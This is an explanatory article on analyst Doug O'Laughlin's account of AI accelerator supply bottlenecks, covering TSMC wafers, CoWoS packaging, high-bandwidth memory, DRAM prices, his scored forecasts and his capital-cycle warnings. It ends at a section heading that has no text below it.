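# Doug O'Laughlin on AI chip supply bottlenecks: TSMC, CoWoS packaging and HBM

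## Who O'Laughlin is and what limits the output of AI chips

Doug O'Laughlin is a semiconductor analyst who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge and is president of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and artificial intelligence. In his account, the output of AI chips is limited by a shortage that moves from advanced packaging to high-bandwidth memory, and then to ordinary memory and the newest production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced processors. His profile on Smartkarma, a marketplace for investment research, says that he went from college to Bowie Capital, an investment firm in Texas, where he grew curious about the end of Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and its effect on chip stocks, and that he started the newsletter to pursue the question. *Lessons from Doug O'Laughlin*,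 a guide to his posts, describes the newsletter as plain-English writing for an investment audience, and he told ChinaTalk, in *Semis 101 with Asianometry and Fabricated Knowledge*, that he writes almost everything "from a financial perspective". The newsletter has more than 58,000 free subscribers and over 1,000 paying ones, according to SideStack, a newsletter directory whose figures are undated.

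By 14 November 2024 he was speaking for SemiAnalysis alongside its founder, Dylan Patel, in a joint interview with the technology newsletter Stratechery, and a ChinaFile biography from June 2025 gives his title as president. The firm has a financial interest in the subject. It sells a model of accelerator and memory supply that uses wafer and packaging orders to estimate companies' revenue, and its *Core Research* service, the business O'Laughlin builds, offers investors notice of capacity shifts before the rest of the market has absorbed them. Wallstreetcn's *Both Analyst and Investor* (2026) put the firm's expected revenue for 2026 above $100 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, and noted that the companies it writes about are often its clients and that Patel owns stakes in about 20 startups. In July 2026 a fund called SemiAnalysis Capital Fund I filed a notice with the US securities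 regulator, as Pipeline Road reported. There is also some evidence of independence. Patel published a pessimistic note on Nvidia's Rubin chips days after Nvidia's chief executive had praised the firm on stage, according to Abram Brown's profile in The Information (2026). Clients who trade on a supply forecast also soon learn whether it was right. Still, a firm that sells early warning of shortages benefits when shortages look frequent and important, which is a good reason to check O'Laughlin's dated forecasts against company results and outside data.

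### From wafer to finished accelerator

An AI accelerator is a chip package built to train or run AI models, such as an Nvidia GPU (graphics processing unit) or a Google TPU (tensor processing unit). Each package contains several pieces of silicon from different factories. Nvidia's H100, the company's top data-centre product in 2023, is a useful example because its layout is simple and later accelerators follow the same plan with more parts. Most of the details below come from *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023), a SemiAnalysis report that O'Laughlin did not co-write.

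The logic chip, which does the arithmetic, sits in the middle of the package. It starts as part of a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across on which a factory builds many copies of the same circuit at once, layer by layer, over months. A saw then cuts the wafer into separate chips, or dies. The H100's logic die measures 814 square millimetres, close to the limit of 858 square millimetres (26 by 33 millimetres) that a lithography machine, which prints the circuit pattern, can expose at once. Roughly 60 dies of this size fit on one wafer, and defects ruin some of them. Because all chips start on wafers, chipmakers measure a factory's capacity in wafers per month.

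TSMC makes the H100 die in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, on a customised process called 4N. In 2023 the die counted as leading-edge logic, meaning processors made with the newest manufacturing processes. TSMC makes most of these processors. The main accelerators have since moved to N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre family of processes, and N3 wafers ran short in 2026.

A processor this fast is hard to keep supplied with data. The weights of a large AI model, the learned numbers that determine its output, can take up terabytes. The logic die can hold only a small fraction of them, so the accelerator has to keep fetching weights from memory. The speed of fetching often determines the speed of the whole machine, a problem engineers call the memory wall.

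The standard working memory of computers is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as a small electric charge. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies, typically eight in 2023, on a base die that acts as the controller. Vertical connections through the silicon link the layers. An HBM stack of that generation exchanges data over a path 1,024 bits wide, sixteen times the width of an ordinary DDR5 memory module. Its wires are also far shorter, millimetres rather than centimetres, which reduces the energy needed to move each bit.

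The H100 has six places for HBM around its logic die. The most common version fills five with 16-gigabyte stacks, for 80 gigabytes in total, and the sixth holds a blank piece of silicon that keeps the package mechanically sound.

Freed, Pilz and colleagues (2026) write in *High Bandwidth Memory*, a primer from the research institute RAND, that only three companies produce HBM at a globally competitive scale, in a handful of facilities in East Asia. A buyer may have fewer than three options, because an accelerator designed for one generation of HBM can't use spare capacity in an older one. In mid-2023, SK Hynix held more than 95% of the market for HBM3, the version that most H100s used, while Micron was still struggling to make the best grade of the previous version. HBM also competes for wafers with commodity DRAM, the ordinary kind used in servers, PCs and phones. Unless a manufacturer adds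 production lines or gets more out of each wafer, it can only make more HBM by making less of other DRAM.

The third input is the packaging that connects the logic die to the HBM. HBM needs so many connections, so close together, that neither a circuit board nor the base of a normal chip package can carry them. TSMC's solution is CoWoS, short for Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate. TSMC first makes a wafer of interposers, which are layers of fine wiring that connect the logic die to the HBM. In the H100, the interposer is a sheet of silicon about a tenth of a millimetre thick, with no transistors. TSMC then places the logic die and HBM stacks side by side on each interposer, cuts the assemblies apart, and mounts each one on a substrate, a larger base whose contacts lead to the circuit board.

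An interposer has to hold the memory as well as a logic die that is already close to the largest size that can be printed in one exposure, so TSMC prints the interposer in several exposures and stitches them together. The interposer of AMD's MI300, a rival to the H100, covered about 3.5 times the area of a single exposure. Silicon sheets much larger than that tend to crack or peel, and TSMC developed a variant, CoWoS-L, that embeds small silicon bridges in an organic layer instead. Fewer packages fit on a wafer as they get bigger, so a CoWoS line that processes the same number of wafers each month produces fewer accelerators.

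Other companies, including Intel, Samsung and the Taiwanese assembler ASE, offered comparable packaging in 2023, but only CoWoS ran in high volume for accelerators. TSMC even made and packaged the accelerators of Intel's Habana division. An H100 therefore depends on TSMC for both its logic die and its packaging. TSMC makes the dies and packages them in different factories with different machines, so it can have plenty of capacity for one and too little for the other.

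In 2023, more logic wafers would not have increased H100 output, because the later stages of production had no room for them. Logic and memory are made in parallel by different companies, and the parts come together only at packaging. Nvidia had ordered large numbers of H100 wafers well before it could use them, partly because weak PC and smartphone sales had left TSMC's lines underused and the terms were good. TSMC kept these wafers, almost finished, in what the industry calls a die bank until the later stages could take them.

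### The smallest supply sets the output

The die bank illustrates the rule behind all talk of bottlenecks. A logic die without memory is useless, and so is a stack of HBM with no package to go into. The number of accelerators that the industry can finish in a given period therefore equals the smallest of the three supplies:

output = min(logic supply, HBM supply, packaging supply)

The comparison only works if all three are in the same unit, finished accelerators, and the conversion takes some care:

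- Logic supply is the number of wafers, times the good dies on each wafer, divided by the logic dies in one accelerator.
- HBM supply is the number of stacks divided by the stacks in one accelerator.
- Packaging supply is the number of CoWoS wafers times the good packages on each.

Raw quantities of components can mislead badly, because what matters is how many accelerators each supply could support. Patel and colleagues expected Nvidia to exceed 400,000 H100s a quarter as it expanded production. At 60 dies per wafer, 400,000 H100s need fewer than 7,000 logic wafers, before allowing for defects. They also need two million working stacks of HBM, which contain 16 million DRAM dies at eight layers per stack.

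An example with invented numbers shows how the limits interact. Suppose that in one year there are enough logic dies for 1.0 million accelerators and enough packaging capacity for 0.9 million. Each accelerator needs eight stacks of HBM, and memory makers deliver 6.4 million stacks, which limits output to 0.8 million accelerators. If memory makers then raise deliveries by 25%, to 8.0 million stacks, there is enough memory for 1.0 million accelerators. Output rises by only 12.5%, to 0.9 million, because packaging is now the limit, and 0.8 million stacks are left unused. The last column of the table shows what happens if TSMC also expands packaging by 25%.

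| Supply, in millions of accelerators (invented numbers) | At the start | 25% more HBM | 25% more packaging as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| HBM | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Packaging | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| Output | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

After that step, logic and memory both limit output to 1.0 million accelerators. Expanding only one of them would add nothing, so the industry would have to expand both to make any more.

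The same arithmetic explains why investors care so much about which input is scarce. At the start of the example, eight more stacks of HBM are worth a whole accelerator to the buyer, while another slot on a packaging line is worth nothing, so the memory makers can raise their prices but the packager can't. Once HBM supply catches up, the bargaining power passes to the packager. Investors would pay for analysis that predicts when that will happen.

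Real supply chains are less rigid than the formula. Dies stockpiled in one quarter can go into accelerators in the next, so a quarter's output may exceed what its logic production would allow. Designers can also change the number of memory stacks per accelerator. If the accelerator in the example used seven, the original 6.4 million stacks would be enough for about 914,000 units and packaging would be the limit from the outset, though each accelerator would hold less memory and perform worse on large models. Accelerators also share CoWoS lines with networking chips and other specialised processors, and capacity is divided among customers, so one chip designer may have packaging to spare while a competitor has none. These factors change the numbers at the margin, but extra logic dies still cannot replace missing memory.

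The rule is close to a truism as arithmetic, and nobody in the industry disputes it, but the supplies are hard to measure. Chipmakers do not publish how many good dies they get from a wafer or how they divide packaging capacity among customers, so an outsider has to estimate all three supplies. Small errors matter when the supplies are close together. In the example, packaging starts only 12.5% above memory, so an analyst who overestimated HBM supply by 15% would name the wrong bottleneck. Forecasting is even harder because it requires estimating how quickly each supply will grow, and new packaging and HBM capacity takes a long time to arrive.

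Relieving one shortage therefore exposes the next, and expanding the scarcest supply raises output only until the next-scarcest becomes the limit. In a post summarised in *Lessons from Doug O'Laughlin*, O'Laughlin argues that better chips expose new limits in packaging, in the links between chips, and in power and cooling. "The bottlenecks will shift," he wrote in his *2026 AI & Semiconductor Outlook*, published in January 2026. He expected share prices to behave like a game of "whack-a-mole", with one group of suppliers after another falling back as its shortage eased.

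## His writing up to 2024: packaging, then high-bandwidth memory

O'Laughlin was writing about chip designers' dependence on TSMC before AI chips ran short. His 2022 post "Fabs Are in Favor" dealt with fabless companies, which design chips but own no factories. According to *Lessons from Doug O'Laughlin*, he noted that many of the large ones effectively relied on TSMC alone, and that the shortages of the time had pushed some into long-term supply agreements they could not cancel. He also warned that money alone would not rebuild Taiwan's manufacturing ecosystem elsewhere. He had identified the right company, but the post was about wafers, and in 2023 TSMC had enough wafers but too little packaging capacity.

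O'Laughlin covered packaging in a separate primer. Chipmakers divide their work into a front end, where they build circuits on the wafer, and a back end, where they cut, package and test the chips. The back end was long neglected, but O'Laughlin argued, in the same guide's summary, that it became strategically important as transistors grew harder to shrink, because joining several dies in one package was another way to make a faster machine. In a series on equipment makers, he called wafer-level packaging an underappreciated market, since back-end processes had begun to resemble front-end ones. CoWoS is a good example of this.

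### How TSMC makes a CoWoS package

Patel, Xie and Wong (2023), in *AI Expansion*, described the steps for CoWoS-S, the H100's version:

1. TSMC takes a blank silicon wafer, prints a pattern of small holes on it and etches them deep into the silicon. It lines the holes with insulation and fills them with copper. These are through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical wires that will carry power and data between the dies and the circuit board. At this stage they stop short of the wafer's far side.
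2. On top of the vias TSMC builds several layers of horizontal wiring. For each layer it deposits an insulator, etches channels, fills them with copper and polishes the surface flat. It finishes with tiny copper pillars tipped with solder.
3. Machines place tested logic dies and HBM stacks on the pillars, and an oven melts the solder to fix them in place. Resin fills the gaps underneath and then encases the dies.
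4. TSMC turns the wafer over and grinds the back down until the copper vias show.
5. It adds larger solder bumps to the exposed side, cuts the wafer into separate packages and solders each one to its substrate.

The first two steps use lithography, etching, deposition and polishing, the basic operations of a chip factory. Assembly companies such as ASE and Amkor mostly lack that equipment, so they had to buy the silicon interposers for similar packages from a chip manufacturer such as UMC.

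The order of the steps also makes mistakes expensive, because finished processors and memory are already attached to the wafer when TSMC grinds it. Shilov (2023), in *TSMC*, reported analysts' view that this risk discouraged the assembly companies from expanding. Their margins on the work were thin, and an error in a package with four logic dies and eight HBM stacks costs them hundreds or thousands of dollars, compared with one chip in ordinary packaging.

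### Why packaging ran short in 2023

Patel and colleagues reported in July 2023 that, after the slump in PC and phone sales, TSMC was running the N5 process family, which includes the H100's 4N process, at less than 70% of capacity. Nvidia could use the spare capacity. CoWoS and HBM were in short supply because AI already accounted for most of the demand for both and had used up their spare capacity in the first quarter of 2023.

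TSMC could ease the CoWoS shortage somewhat with factories it already had. Its lines for packaging smartphone processors were partly idle, and their machines could do some CoWoS steps, such as plating, grinding and moulding. In June 2023 it had also opened a packaging plant in Zhunan that was bigger than all its other packaging plants combined, with clean-room space for perhaps a million wafers a year across several packaging methods. Most of that space had no machines yet, and TSMC was placing rush orders for them.

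Estimates of how long the shortage would last varied. On 5 July Patel and colleagues expected the H100 to stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024, and three weeks later they expected GPU shortages through the second quarter. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, thought the tightness would ease towards the end of 2024. In September its chairman, Mark Liu, said the company was meeting about 80% of customers' needs and would need another year and a half to catch up, until about early 2025.

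If TSMC could meet 80% of demand in 2023, Liu's figure, and doubled its CoWoS capacity in 2024, as Wei had promised, it could serve roughly 1.6 times the 2023 demand. Demand growth above 60% would leave it short again, and bigger packages would lower that threshold.

By March 2024 O'Laughlin's attention had moved to memory. That month he recorded an interview with the podcast Software Snack Bites, and the host's chapter list includes "Why HBM is So Important to Scaling" and "Why TSMC Isn't As Big of a Bottleneck as You Might Think". The host wrote these headings, so they are evidence of what O'Laughlin emphasized but of little else. His view also wasn't independent of the SemiAnalysis reports, since Stratechery had interviewed him and Patel together as early as September 2023.

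### The case for memory as the next constraint

In his outlook for 2024, according to *Lessons*, O'Laughlin said that HBM's availability could limit how many accelerators the industry built, and that its bandwidth could limit how useful each one was. Memory makers' sales soon supported the first claim. Early in 2024, Ki-Tae Kim, an SK Hynix vice president, said that the year's HBM was "already 'sold out'", according to HotHardware's *AI Arms Race Fuels HBM Memory Shortage*. By the middle of the year, Micron had sold its HBM for both 2024 and 2025, Tran reported in *AI Memory Supply Chain Is Still Lagging Demand*. These sales don't prove that HBM had become scarcer than packaging, because both can sell out at once.

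According to *Lessons*, O'Laughlin's early 2024 post "Why HBM Is the Hottest Thing in Memory" gave two connected reasons why supply would be slow to catch up. HBM dies are larger for the same amount of memory, so any substantial growth in volume takes a lot of capital, and the memory makers were just coming out of a deep slump with little money to spend. He expected them to put what they had into HBM, at the expense of ordinary DRAM and of NAND, the flash memory used for storage.

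HBM needs more silicon per bit than ordinary DRAM, partly because every DRAM die in a stack except the top one needs through-silicon vias to pass power and data to the die above. The vias take up area that could otherwise hold memory cells. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) gives a density of 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre for SK Hynix's DDR4, an ordinary DRAM, and 0.16 for its HBM3. At those densities, each bit of HBM3 takes 85% more silicon.

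A 16-gigabit die takes up 100 square millimetres as HBM3 and 54 as DDR4. The 40 HBM3 dies in an H100 therefore have a combined area of 4,000 square millimetres, almost five times that of its logic die.

Manufacturing losses add to the penalty. One bad connection can ruin a whole stack, including its good dies. If each bonding step succeeds with probability *y* and a stack needs *n* steps, the share of good stacks is *y* to the power *n*. With 99% success per step, eight steps leave 92% of stacks working and twelve leave 89% (Patel and colleagues give 87% for the twelve-layer stack). Dividing 1.85 by these shares gives the silicon needed per working bit, which is between 2.0 and 2.1 times that of ordinary DRAM.

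The usual estimate is higher. *The Memory Misread* credits Micron with the figure of about three times as many wafers per bit as DDR5. Stacking at a 99% yield can't account for the difference. Some of it probably comes from dies that fail before stacking, which Patel and colleagues consider the larger problem, and some from which products are compared. In March 2024 the market researcher TrendForce put HBM yields, including packaging, 20–30% below DDR5's, according to TechPowerUp (2024). If that gap is a proportion of DDR5's yield, it raises the ratio from 1.85 to between 2.3 and 2.6. Three is therefore a reasonable round number, but the ratio depends on the product and on how well a factory is running. By March 2026 Dylan Patel was using four, according to Wallstreetcn's *The computing power bottleneck has shifted from CoWoS to EUV* (2026).

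### What the penalty does to the supply of memory

Suppose a memory maker processes 100 DRAM wafers a month and moves 10 of them to HBM. Ordinary output falls by 10%. At a ratio of three, the 10 HBM wafers produce only as many bits as 3.3 ordinary wafers would, so total output falls from 100 to 93.3, or by 6.7%. In general, moving a fraction *f* of the wafers at a ratio of *r* cuts the total by *f* × (1 − 1/*r*). The loss doesn't change much across the plausible range of ratios:

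| Wafers per bit, HBM relative to ordinary DRAM | Ordinary DRAM output | HBM output | Total bits | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 (die area only) | 90 | 5.4 | 95.4 | −4.6% |
| 3 | 90 | 3.3 | 93.3 | −6.7% |
| 4 | 90 | 2.5 | 92.5 | −7.5% |

To keep ordinary output at 100 and make the same HBM, the company would have to add 10 wafers of capacity for 3.3 wafers' worth of extra bits, which is O'Laughlin's point about capital. HBM also takes up a larger share of wafers than of bits. If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, then HBM that makes up 10% of all bits occupies 25% of the wafers.

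Memory makers used to be able to grow more cheaply by fitting more bits on each wafer. DRAM density once doubled every 18 months, but it only doubled over the last decade, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*, published in September 2024. That is about 7% a year. A year of gains at the old rate would have far exceeded the bits lost by moving a tenth of the wafers to HBM, but a year at the current rate roughly replaces them and leaves nothing for growth in demand.

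Converting a DRAM line to HBM also requires extra etching, deposition and plating machines to make the vias, as well as grinders and equipment that holds the thinned wafers. In 2025 Patel and colleagues named the tools for making vias as the main bottleneck in conversion. TrendForce estimated that HBM took one and a half to two months longer to make than DDR5, and over two quarters from the start of a wafer to the finished package, so buyers had to commit early. By March 2024 they had already placed most of that year's orders, which they could cancel only if the product failed validation.

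The memory makers accepted all this because HBM sold at a high price. HBM takes three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so it has to sell for three times as much per gigabyte to match the revenue per wafer, before the extra cost of stacking. SemiAnalysis put the price in 2024 at three times that of DDR5 or more. In conference slides that August, the memory analysts Handy and Webb (2024) put the price at six times DDR5's and the production cost at two to three times. At six times the price, a wafer of HBM earns twice as much as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. They blamed the high price on shortages and on buyers' reliance on single suppliers, so the incentive to convert wafers could fade as HBM supply improved or as ordinary DRAM became more expensive.

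Memory makers had a strong incentive to invest in HBM in 2024. TrendForce expected Samsung to have capacity for about 130,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of the year and SK Hynix about 120,000. These plans fit O'Laughlin's expectation that scarce money would go to HBM first. His inference that ordinary memory would suffer was the more useful part of the post, since ordinary DRAM later ran short and its price rose.

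### His ranking of the memory makers

In early 2024, O'Laughlin favoured SK Hynix as the clearest way to invest in HBM. He expected Micron to benefit too, and considered Samsung less of a pure bet on memory. In July 2023, Patel and colleagues had ranked SK Hynix first, Samsung second and Micron "furthest behind". They doubted Micron's claim that it would ship leading-edge HBM early in 2024.

Micron did better than they expected. By 2025 Patel and colleagues were describing its "surprising leapfrog" in HBM, while Samsung's yields were the worst of the three. This helped Samsung's competitors, because the wafers it wasted tightened DRAM supply and raised prices.

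O'Laughlin's order looks better in hindsight, but he was judging shares, while Patel and colleagues were judging technology and volume. Samsung also sells phones and many other products, so its shares would have been a diluted investment in HBM even if its yields had been excellent. O'Laughlin was also writing at least half a year later, when more information was available.

### His warning about overbuilding

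Despite this optimism, O'Laughlin warned in the HBM post that memory was still capital-intensive and cyclical, and that companies could build too much even with new demand from AI. In his outlook for 2024, he gave the same warning about the makers of chipmaking machines, which could end up with excess capacity even if AI became a lasting market.

This can happen without any fall in demand for chips, because chipmakers buy machines mainly to expand. Hypothetically, if demand rises from 100 units to 150 in one year and to 180 in the next, chipmakers need machines for 50 more units in the first year and 30 more in the second. Machine sales therefore fall by 40% in the second year, even though chip demand grows by 20%.

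Handy and Webb described a similar effect in memory orders. During a boom, customers order enough for expected growth, add backup orders in case a supplier fails them, and build up stock. When growth slows, they stop doing all three and start using the stock. By the analysts' rule of thumb, this turns a 10% decline into a 30% one. They thought oversupply of HBM was inevitable and would cause a price collapse. One of their two likely scenarios was a correction in 2026, but memory was scarce that year. O'Laughlin's warning, as *Lessons* summarises it, had no date, which makes it harder to prove wrong than theirs but less useful to an investor deciding when to sell.

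## His account of 2025 and his forecasts for 2026

In his annual outlook, published in January in Fabricated Knowledge (2026), O'Laughlin wrote that AI spending in 2025 had "stepped down the stack" and that the bottlenecks had moved from GPUs "to the things that feed and connect them". Memory feeds GPUs with data, and optical links increasingly connect them. Accelerators in a large cluster exchange data over glass fibre, and each end of a link needs a transceiver, a module that uses a laser to turn electrical signals into light. He reported a complete shortage of several kinds of laser. Such a shortage can keep a buyer from connecting thousands of accelerators, though it doesn't stop anyone from making them. Orders for 800-gigabit transceivers had also piled up before the faster generation had really begun.

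### How the HBM shortage reached ordinary memory

He had been optimistic about HBM for 2025, but he admitted he had not expected its shortage to affect other memory so strongly. Once HBM sold out, ordinary DRAM became scarce too, and he said DRAM prices rise sharply when supply tightens.

The first step in O'Laughlin's chain follows from HBM and ordinary DRAM being made from the same wafers. The technology critic Ed Zitron put HBM's share of all DRAM wafers at 23% in *The Hater's Guide To The Memory Crisis* (July 2026). If HBM needs three times as many wafers per bit, those wafers yield only about 9% of the industry's bits. AI companies also buy a lot of what the remaining wafers produce. An AI server needs eight to ten times as much DRAM as a traditional one, according to Fortune (2026). By Zitron's count, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 systems holds 20.7 terabytes of HBM and 17 terabytes of the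 low-power DRAM used in phones. O'Laughlin's chain therefore leaves out part of the pressure, since AI would have tightened the supply of ordinary memory to some extent even if HBM had used no extra silicon.

The second step, from a tight market to a price explosion, depends on how slowly supply and demand respond. Patel, Wang and Xie (2026) explain in *Memory Mania*, a SemiAnalysis report, that new DRAM capacity can take years to arrive. Buyers can't easily cut back either, because a server is useless without memory. Suppose, for illustration, that a 1% rise in price reduces purchases by only 0.2%. If memory makers move a tenth of their ordinary DRAM wafers to HBM, the price of ordinary DRAM has to rise by about 69% before demand falls to match supply. Sales of phones and PCs are the most likely to fall. O'Laughlin expected memory costs to push up phone prices until people bought fewer phones.

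By then, margins on commodity DRAM had overtaken those on HBM, said Ray Wang, who co-wrote *Memory Mania*, in Odd Lots' *Ray Wang on How AI Is Causing DRAM Prices to Surge*. The shortage could therefore raise costs for accelerator companies, which may have to pay more for HBM to keep its share of the wafers.

### How he scored his calls for 2025

O'Laughlin graded his predictions by share prices. Four of them concern supply:

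| Call for 2025 | Share price changes he cited | His verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Optics, his most optimistic call | Lumentum +331%, Tower +128%, Fabrinet +107% | Worked |
| HBM | Micron +228% | Worked |
| Avoid flash memory and hard drives | Western Digital +270% | Missed |
| Equipment makers "middle of road" | Lam Research +139%, KLA +93% | Missed |

Share prices are a loose test of a supply forecast. Micron also sells ordinary DRAM, so part of its gain probably came from the spillover he had underestimated. By his own account, the equipment makers' revenue did not grow rapidly and investors paid more for each dollar of earnings, so he was more accurate about equipment sales than about share prices.

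His advice to avoid flash is harder to excuse, because he had argued in early 2024 that HBM would draw investment away from flash, which pointed towards a shortage. By late 2025 the shortage had spread to flash. That November, Samsung announced that it would switch some flash production to DRAM, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?* (2026).

### The forecasts for 2026

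The Fabricated Knowledge outlook ends with a list of predictions, four of which bear on chip supply:

- **Chip fabrication:** "The foundry becomes the next bottleneck, as TSMC refuses to add capacity." (A foundry makes chips that other companies design.) TSMC's shares would have an excellent year, and Intel's foundry business and Samsung might benefit too.
- **Equipment:** Makers of chipmaking machines would have their best year ever, with "30-40% WFE growth", meaning spending on wafer fab equipment. He had in mind the second half of 2026 and first half of 2027, compared with the twelve months before.
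- **Memory:** The market would stay strong all year, with "pricing relief" in the second half "as capacity is added in 2027".
- **Shares:** There would probably be "a rolling correction or two", likely violent, as one bottleneck after another eased. One group of suppliers would fall 20%, most likely memory in the second half.

His case for the foundry forecast was that AI chips were filling TSMC's newest production lines and pushing PC and phone chips out to other manufacturers, just as HBM had pushed out ordinary DRAM. He was less certain than the list suggests. Earlier in the outlook he gave the foundry only a "non-zero chance" of becoming the next bottleneck, and he said AI networking probably was the bottleneck and would remain so. The forecast would pass a loose test if TSMC's wafers were scarce, but it would pass a strict one only if more wafers, with nothing else changed, would have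 produced more accelerators.

The first two forecasts are also hard to reconcile, because TSMC is one of the largest buyers of chipmaking machines. Suppose it accounted for a quarter of all equipment spending and kept its own spending flat. Everyone else would then have to spend 40% to 53% more for the total to grow by 30% to 40%. That is possible, since memory makers are rushing to expand and Chinese factories are bringing orders forward, as O'Laughlin noted. But the two forecasts fit together more easily if "refuses" means that TSMC would add capacity too slowly. Machines ordered in late 2026 would add little to that year's output anyway.

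The memory forecast is also ambiguous, because "relief" could mean falling prices or only slower increases, and he gave no figure. He expected relief before the new capacity arrived, which could happen if buyers anticipated it and stopped stockpiling, or if enough phone and PC customers gave up buying.

By late February he was looking past chips altogether. In an interview with the technology talk show TBPN, he called TSMC short of capacity on every process and expected electricity to become the hard ceiling once chip supply stabilised, according to TBPN Digest's *Doug O'Laughlin* (2026). Nvidia had allocated more chips than its customers had power to run, he said, while Google had both. (The digest wrongly calls him the founder of SemiAnalysis, so its paraphrases need some caution.)

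### The capital cycle

O'Laughlin expects the boom to end badly for some of the companies in it. He reasons from the capital cycle, a pattern in which shortages raise profits, profits attract investment, and the new capacity ends in a glut. In a November 2023 essay, he was already comparing AI infrastructure with the capacity built during the telecom bubble. *The Rise and Fall of the Telecom Bubble* (Telecom Digest Moderator, 2023) excerpts that essay. He discussed the role of debt in "Capital Cycles and AI" in January 2025 and again that December in *Lessons from History* (2025), a long essay on the American railroads.

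Between 1880 and 1890, American railroads grew from 93,000 to 164,000 miles of track, largely with money raised on Wall Street. By 1893 there were five transcontinental lines and barely enough traffic for two. Price wars had cut the freight rate from Chicago to New York by more than 40% since 1873, and by 1897 companies owning a quarter of the country's track had failed. The Great Northern, which had borrowed little, survived intact. O'Laughlin stresses in Fabricated Knowledge that trouble in the capital markets set off the crashes of 1873 and 1893, as European investors who needed cash sold their American securities.

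He concludes from this that "in every capital cycle, supply comes first" and demand has to catch up. He believes demand for AI will do so, but he would take a price war between AI models as a sign of overbuilding. He also watches how much installed capacity is in use and how much debt is tied to it. In his view, Oracle was relying on debt the most at the end of 2025, with plans to borrow $100 billion over four years.

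Capital itself could become the scarcest input. SemiAnalysis calculated that the largest cloud companies could raise about $6 trillion if they reinvested all their free cash flow, took on a moderate amount of debt and set up separate companies to borrow more. The US corporate bond market is about $11.4 trillion, and O'Laughlin doubted that it could absorb that much. He called financing the one constraint on the AI build-out that he had not foreseen.

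Suppliers were also helping to finance their own customers. Nvidia buys shares in a company that rents out GPUs, and the company buys more GPUs, then borrows against them to buy still more. If a hypothetical $10 billion investment supports another $20 billion of borrowing, the supplier gets $30 billion of sales, a third of it paid for with its own money. AMD instead gave OpenAI warrants, or rights to buy AMD shares, and AMD chips bought by partners such as Oracle counted towards earning them, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis's Doug O'Laughlin* (2025). O'Laughlin considers such circular financing legal and fairly normal for a capital cycle. The danger is that orders can grow faster than the customers' own income, and a fall in share prices or tighter credit can then cut both funding and orders.

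One of his warning signs was that memory buyers were increasingly placing orders they could neither cancel nor return, which had also happened nine months before the previous cycle's peak. The same gap from January 2026 would put the next peak around October, roughly when he expected prices to ease. But he thought this cycle would last much longer because of the scale of AI, and one earlier cycle is weak evidence for how long the gap will be.

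### Whether the demand is real

If much of the demand is speculative or counted twice, the shortage is a poor measure of how many chips customers need. Patel and colleagues write that memory customers placed double and triple orders during the pandemic to secure supply, and that manufacturers struggled to tell real demand from panic. Earlier memory booms usually ended within one or two years as new capacity arrived. After the Windows PC boom of 1993, companies announced about 50 new factories in 1995–96, and DRAM prices fell by more than 60%.

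Zitron makes a more fundamental objection. He argues that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were spending $765 billion in 2026 because they had run out of other ideas for rapid growth and feared falling behind one another, and that consumers had not asked for it. None of the four had disclosed its AI revenue. In Where's Your Ed At's *Don't Look Up*, he guesses that 70% to 90% of the world's compute revenue depends on venture capital keeping the AI labs in business. Nvidia buys about 65% of all HBM, so a cut in spending by even one of its largest customers could leave memory makers with unused HBM capacity. Zitron expects an enormous glut if they convert that capacity to ordinary DRAM.

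That would reverse O'Laughlin's chain. If all the HBM wafers in Zitron's estimate returned to ordinary DRAM, its output would rise by 30% and, under the illustrative assumption used earlier, its price would fall by 73%. A total collapse in HBM demand would be extreme, and conversion would take time, but the same slow response that made prices jump would make them fall just as sharply.

In October 2025, O'Laughlin compared the AI boom to 1998 rather than 1999, before the wildest phase of the dot-com bubble, and thought it could run to the end of 2026, according to TBPN Digest's *Are we in a GPU bubble?* (2025). One reason was that the main spenders were among the most profitable companies in the world. Apple, Google, Amazon and Meta could borrow at only half a percentage point above the US government's rate, and he expected interest rates to fall further. He also thought there was too much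 scepticism about AI for the market to be at its peak.

In his January outlook, he also wrote that memory companies were still running down their inventories, and that he would become cautious once those inventories began to build up. The falling inventories are weak evidence against double ordering, because inventories also fell during the pandemic boom, and panic buyers draw down their suppliers' inventories as they build up their own.

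The rental market offers better evidence. In February 2026 O'Laughlin said that the most bullish signal of all was that H100s were completely sold out. A company worried about future supply might hoard new chips, but it has little reason to rent an old model it doesn't intend to use. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February alone, and *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis report, says that it would have added more with more computing power. This is hard to reconcile with Zitron's claim that the labs never seem to turn away business for lack of compute.

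The stronger part of Zitron's case concerns whether customers will pay enough to cover the cost of the build-out, and none of this settles that question. O'Laughlin partly agrees with him. He expects much of the capital to be "incinerated" and is sure that someone will go bankrupt, so the two differ mostly over when this will happen and how much useful demand will remain afterwards. The timing matters most for O'Laughlin's 2026 forecasts, because even badly judged orders use up wafers as long as the buyer can pay.

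The credit market is therefore the biggest risk to his case for a long cycle, and his expectation of cheaper borrowing looked doubtful later in 2026. In *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, Mallaby and Patterson describe yields on some US government bonds at levels last seen in 2007. The Treasury secretary had suggested that AI companies issue fewer long-term bonds, and almost 40% of fund managers in a Bank of America survey named the big cloud companies' AI spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market.

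## What happened in 2026: wafers, memory and the growth of computing power

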